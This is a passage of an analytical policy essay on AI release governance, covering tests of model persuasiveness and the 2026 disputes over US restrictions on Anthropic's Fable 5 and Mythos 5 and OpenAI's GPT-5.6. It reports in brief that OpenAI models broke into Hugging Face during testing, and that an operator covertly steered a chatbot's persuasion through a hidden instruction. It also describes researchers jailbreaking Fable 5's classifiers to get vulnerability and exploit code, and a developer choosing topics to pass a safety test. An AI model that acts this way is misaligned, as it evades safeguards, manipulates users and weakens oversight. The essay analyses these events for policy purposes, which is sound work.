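These numbers overstate how easy persuasion would be, because opinions on candidates are usually harder to change than opinions on a basic income. If only 14% of the effect lasted until election day, as in the follow-up to the debating experiment, the persuader would need 1.7 million conversations instead of 240,000.

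The result also depends on the subject and the audience. Across the ten issues in the debating experiment, the models' lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed. A developer that wanted to pass could pick topics on which people rarely change their minds.

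A shift in opinion also doesn't predict what people will do. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a model's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing. The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing minds but the worst of eight at getting signatures. Talking to a model mostly changed the opinions of people who had been unconvinced, but the signatures it gained came mostly from people who already agreed. A model could therefore pass a safety test based on opinion change and still be very good at mobilising a movement's supporters.

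A threshold could instead compare models with human campaigners, as OpenAI's Reddit test did. Today's models would cross it, but this would not show that they are harmful. In a further test, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. Few people would want a developer to withhold a model for that. However, the models only tied with the coached debaters when they wrote at human length and speed, so a developer could limit how much a model writes when it argues a political case as a safeguard. People who want a thorough answer would then get a shorter one.

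Accuracy would be a better test than persuasiveness. A developer could tell a model to argue for many positions, check its claims and refuse to release it until the share of false ones fell below a set limit. Someone would still have to judge the facts, but not which opinions are dangerous. A model that failed would not need to stay private for long. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on examples of successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by about 5 percentage points with no loss of persuasiveness.

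### Power over political speech

A company that restricted its most persuasive models would have to choose who could still use them. Anthropic could give Mythos Preview to defenders first because most people agree on who defends a power grid, but politics has no agreed defenders, since every party thinks it is defending the country from the others. If a health ministry got access for a vaccination campaign, its opponents could fairly ask why they had been refused, and the ministry might later want to use the model for other purposes, such as defending an unpopular tax.

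Giving everyone the same model would not remove this power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the developer could still favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A company might refuse to argue against a vaccine because the claims against it are false, and later refuse to argue for a tax on AI companies on the grounds that the subject is sensitive. Users would see only a polite refusal in both cases.

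OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning and lobbying are fairer in principle because they apply to every side, but in practice they disadvantage some groups more than others. A national party can hire canvassers, while a tenants' association may have no other help writing to voters. OpenAI must also decide what counts as political, which is itself a political judgement.

A public authority is a less attractive alternative for persuasion than for hacking or biology, because a government that licensed persuasive models would be deciding how well its opponents could argue. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably prevent much of this. Public bodies can more easily defend rules that require honesty and disclosure from everyone, such as a rule that campaigns must tell voters when they are talking to a machine.

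Relying on usage rules has dangers too. OpenAI writes the rules, watches for violations and decides what to publish about them, so outsiders learn only about the campaigns it catches and chooses to report. The rules also do not cover a campaign that trains a small open model on its own computers. Withholding the best commercial models would not stop such a campaign either, and the small Llama model's results suggest that the campaign would lose little persuasive power by doing without them.

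Usage rules also restrict customers, but a chatbot's owner is best placed to misuse it. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because it was so clumsy. A more careful company could persuade users covertly by changing one hidden instruction, as Velez and colleagues did. They argue that outside auditors could detect this by asking a chatbot the same questions over time, since covert persuasion must show up in its answers. But their own chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed, so an auditor would need many accounts, each used to express different opinions, and weeks of ordinary conversation. It would be simpler to let an independent body, like the one that controls access to sensitive biology data, read the instructions the company gives its chatbot.

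## What happened when the US government decided

Between April and July 2026, US officials intervened in three release decisions without published standards or a right of appeal. People who want a public authority to make such decisions usually have in mind one with both. The officials opposed expanding the list of users for Claude Mythos Preview, forced Anthropic to switch off two newer models, and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a launch.

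### The April objection

In April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to let about 70 more organisations use Mythos Preview, for a total of roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons, based on press reports that cited an unnamed official. Officials worried that more users would mean more chances of misuse. This was reasonable, because outsiders had got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Officials also feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, was one of the agencies using it.

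An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Outsiders could not check who was right. If the official's account is correct, the government wanted some defenders to wait partly so that its own agencies would get better service. That is as much a conflict of interest as a company favouring its best customers.

Officials issued no order and cited no law when they objected, and by June they had dropped the objection and approved a list of 111 organisations, many abroad, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026). No official publicly explained the change. Anthropic then told the government that it had added about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The company named in press reports denied having such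 ties. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

If the suspicion was well founded, this is the best example of the government knowing something a developer did not. Anthropic can test a model thoroughly, but it has no intelligence service to find out who is backing an applicant.

### The safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Fable 5's main protection against hackers was a set of classifiers. Anthropic deliberately set them to block a good deal of harmless work along with dangerous requests, and called this extra blocking a safety margin.

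Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades jailbreaks by how far past the margin they reach. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that was probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets it to give one kind of dangerous help, and a universal one gets it to give many kinds.

Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It warned at launch that it probably could not make any model immune to every jailbreak.

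### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards within days and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking ability of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

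The two sides describe the next day differently. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks's account that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used the controls only as "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat it would not describe.

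At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models for everyone, because it could not check its users' nationality.

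Anthropic had told the government about the launch beforehand. One source told Axios that officials had not objected, while Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the company's claim that officials had explicitly approved it. There was no formal procedure, so the two sides had no agreed way to tell whether a lack of objection counted as approval.

### What Amazon's researchers had found

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Sacks called the result "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official said the NSA had verified the findings, according to We Got This Covered, which cited Politico. The public saw neither Amazon's report nor the NSA's assessment.

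Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix any flaws in it. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. At least eight models could write the code for the attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked what any ordinary defender would ask. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a letter against the order signed by more than 100 security specialists. The signatories wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

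Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing dangerous out of Fable 5. If anyone can get the same answer from a model that is free to download, withdrawing Fable 5 protects nobody from that answer. The comparison is weaker evidence about what others could have obtained with the same method, because a method can get past a model's safeguards even when the answer it produces is harmless. Officials needed to know whether the method also worked for tasks at which the underlying model was much better than others, such as building complete attacks.

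Anthropic said that it did not. Its best support came from researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI, who tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, specialists in Lutnick's own department did not share the alarm that had led to his order. Still, officials had some reason to be frightened. Anthropic had told them for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and had then released one behind filters that Amazon got around in days.

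The jailbreak also cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which did not have the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that another reason was officials' suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic could not tell from Lutnick's letter whether it had to address the jailbreak with a better classifier or the suspicion with better vetting of partners.

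### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main problems with using one here. First, Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but his order covered foreigners from every country. Second, a company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States only if it "releases" the technology, typically by handing over something like source code. Fable 5 users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights.

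The government could argue that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology if people need them to develop a cyberweapon, and that a foreign company could use a very large number of answers to train its own model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework plausible on its face. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted whether existing law covered it.

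No court settled the question. The export-control act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after the models became available again (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

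### The case for acting first

The government's best defence is that it could lift a ban later but could not undo an attack. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, in which officials stop the export first and settle the technical merits afterwards. Secrecy can also be justified, because publishing a working jailbreak would teach it to attackers.

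Some invented figures illustrate the limits of this argument. Suppose that a suspension costs Anthropic and its customers $50 million a day, and that a serious jailbreak would allow $1 billion of damage a day. Suspending the model is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the jailbreak is serious. An official who has just heard from the head of Amazon might reasonably put the chance at 10%. If a few days of testing then lower that estimate to 1%, the expected damage falls to $10 million a day, and the official should lift the ban.

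So the argument could justify the ban for the first weekend, but it gets weaker with each day of testing, and the ban lasted 18 days. Anthropic said on the first evening that other models could do the same, and a government laboratory could have checked this claim quickly.

The government also kept more secret than it needed to. Lutnick could have kept the jailbreak confidential and still published the legal basis of his order, the level of danger that justified it and the conditions for lifting it. He could also have given Anthropic, which already had Amazon's report, a written account of the government's concerns. Instead, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence by the time the company shut the models down.

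### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, for approved users, as it had in Anthropic's own releases.

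By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also raised more false alarms during programmers' routine work. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with its testers, advance copies of reports on misuse, and significant computing power for testing and research.

Most of these promises are sensible, and Anthropic had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years. But the promises go far beyond fixing one jailbreak. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale. Outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic offered freely and how much it conceded under pressure.

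The government also kept some influence over the list of partners after the controls ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials to restore other Glasswing members' access to Mythos 5, including that of foreign members. Foreign defenders therefore had to wait for a decision by a government that is not accountable to them.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

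While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" ability. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

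OpenAI agreed, and began a preview for a small group on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) explain in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent names to the government and officials gave feedback. OpenAI's own rules did not require this. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found the beginnings of attacks on Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working attack, so OpenAI rated it below Critical. The company said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

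The White House cleared a wider release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, as Holmberg reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). The model went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. This was the most orderly of the three interventions, because it came before customers depended on the model and ended soon after the tests. But officials did not publish the results or the standard the model had to meet, and customers they rejected could not appeal.

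| | Wider access to Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-5.6, June to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None cited | Export-control law, in a new and disputed use | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Evidence the government disclosed | None; an unnamed official gave reasons | A verbal account to Anthropic | None beyond general security concerns |
| Notice | Before Anthropic added the organisations | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Before the launch |
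| Means of appeal | Negotiation | Negotiation, a licence application or a lawsuit | Negotiation |
| Change before the restriction ended | Officials approved a list of 111 organisations | A new classifier and promises of closer cooperation | Government tests and talks |

### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his legal authority, his technical evidence and his criteria for restoring access. One of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

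Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, sent a longer letter with nine questions on 3 August (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). They asked what standard makes a model a national security risk, which officials apply it, and whether independent experts can take part. They also asked how a company can see the evidence, answer it and appeal, and how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. Another question, central to the bargain that ended the June ban, was what law lets officials demand changes to a model by threatening export controls.

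According to CyberScoop, the senators complained that the government alternated between overstepping, as with Fable 5, and passivity, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. One of those models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the White House had cleared for general release that month. The government's review had concentrated on who could use the model, while the break-in came from OpenAI's own testing.

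They also warned that sudden bans would push customers towards Chinese models. This is plausible, but such bans are probably not the main reason people choose those models. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said that low prices and the freedom to adapt the weights mattered more, although he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made the problem worse.

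The senators asked for an answer within 30 days, but the administration does not appear to have given a public one. On the day of their letter, it announced that it had finished its voluntary framework for reviewing new models but did not disclose its contents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already proposed edits to a draft. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). It was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

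### Company and government compared

Anthropic understood its model better than the government did, and the technical evidence from June mostly supports the company's view that Amazon's finding was minor. The government knew more about possible foreign users. Neither found the jailbreak, although both took part in thousands of hours of testing. Amazon's researchers found it after the launch, which is a good reason to let more outsiders test a model earlier, whoever decides whether to release it.

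The government was quicker to stop a release than to correct itself. It imposed the ban a day after Jassy's call with Bessent, then took two weeks to let the first users return. A company that withholds its own model can also be slow to reverse a mistake, but it loses sales every day it waits, whereas officials lost little by keeping Fable 5 offline.

Neither side was very consistent. Anthropic had weakened its own safety promises in February. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that created the voluntary review and explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Ten days later Lutnick told a company that it needed a licence. An official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had reached. But GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos Preview, had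 been on general sale since April without any such demand for a licence.

The government is in principle much more accountable than a company, because voters can remove it, Congress can question it and judges can overrule it. None of these checks worked within 18 days. Anthropic published a detailed account of the dispute, while the public learned the government's side mostly from Sacks's posts and unnamed officials. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and a company can stop explaining itself at any time.

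Anthropic and the government both had their own interests. Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5 and to look reliable to investors. Some officials had been feuding with the company for months over the military's use of Claude. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the ban and wrote that the Pentagon had been right to kick Anthropic out "forever". The restriction on GPT-5.6 suggests that a grudge was not the government's only motive, since OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. The government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, but that may be because OpenAI agreed and Anthropic did not.

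Anthropic probably made the better decision on Fable 5 itself. The government's caution delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days and added a check by people who were not selling the model. That seems a reasonable delay for a model of that ability.

### What a law could change

Even on the night it shut down Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar argument days before the order, calling for decisions based on third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic obeyed the order at once, and its objections concerned the evidence and the procedure. This weakens the sceptical view that the company was supporting an ideal regulator while resisting the real one.

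The three episodes are good evidence against letting officials improvise, but much weaker evidence against a licensing law, because the worst failures came from the lack of a standard, written evidence, a deadline and an appeal, all of which a law could supply. By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had begun drafting one possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on added ability. A company should not score jailbreaks of its own models, but a regulator could use such a scale.

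Passing a law would not be enough, however. Lutnick's order already rested on a statute broad enough to let him act without giving reasons. An emergency power over AI could be just as vague, and a regulator would still face pressure from politicians and from the companies it regulates. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately but make the suspension lapse after a week unless they gave the developer their evidence and persuaded an independent panel to extend it. Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 on 12 June under such a rule, but to keep it suspended after 19 June he would have had to show the panel what Amazon's method could do that Claude Haiku could not.
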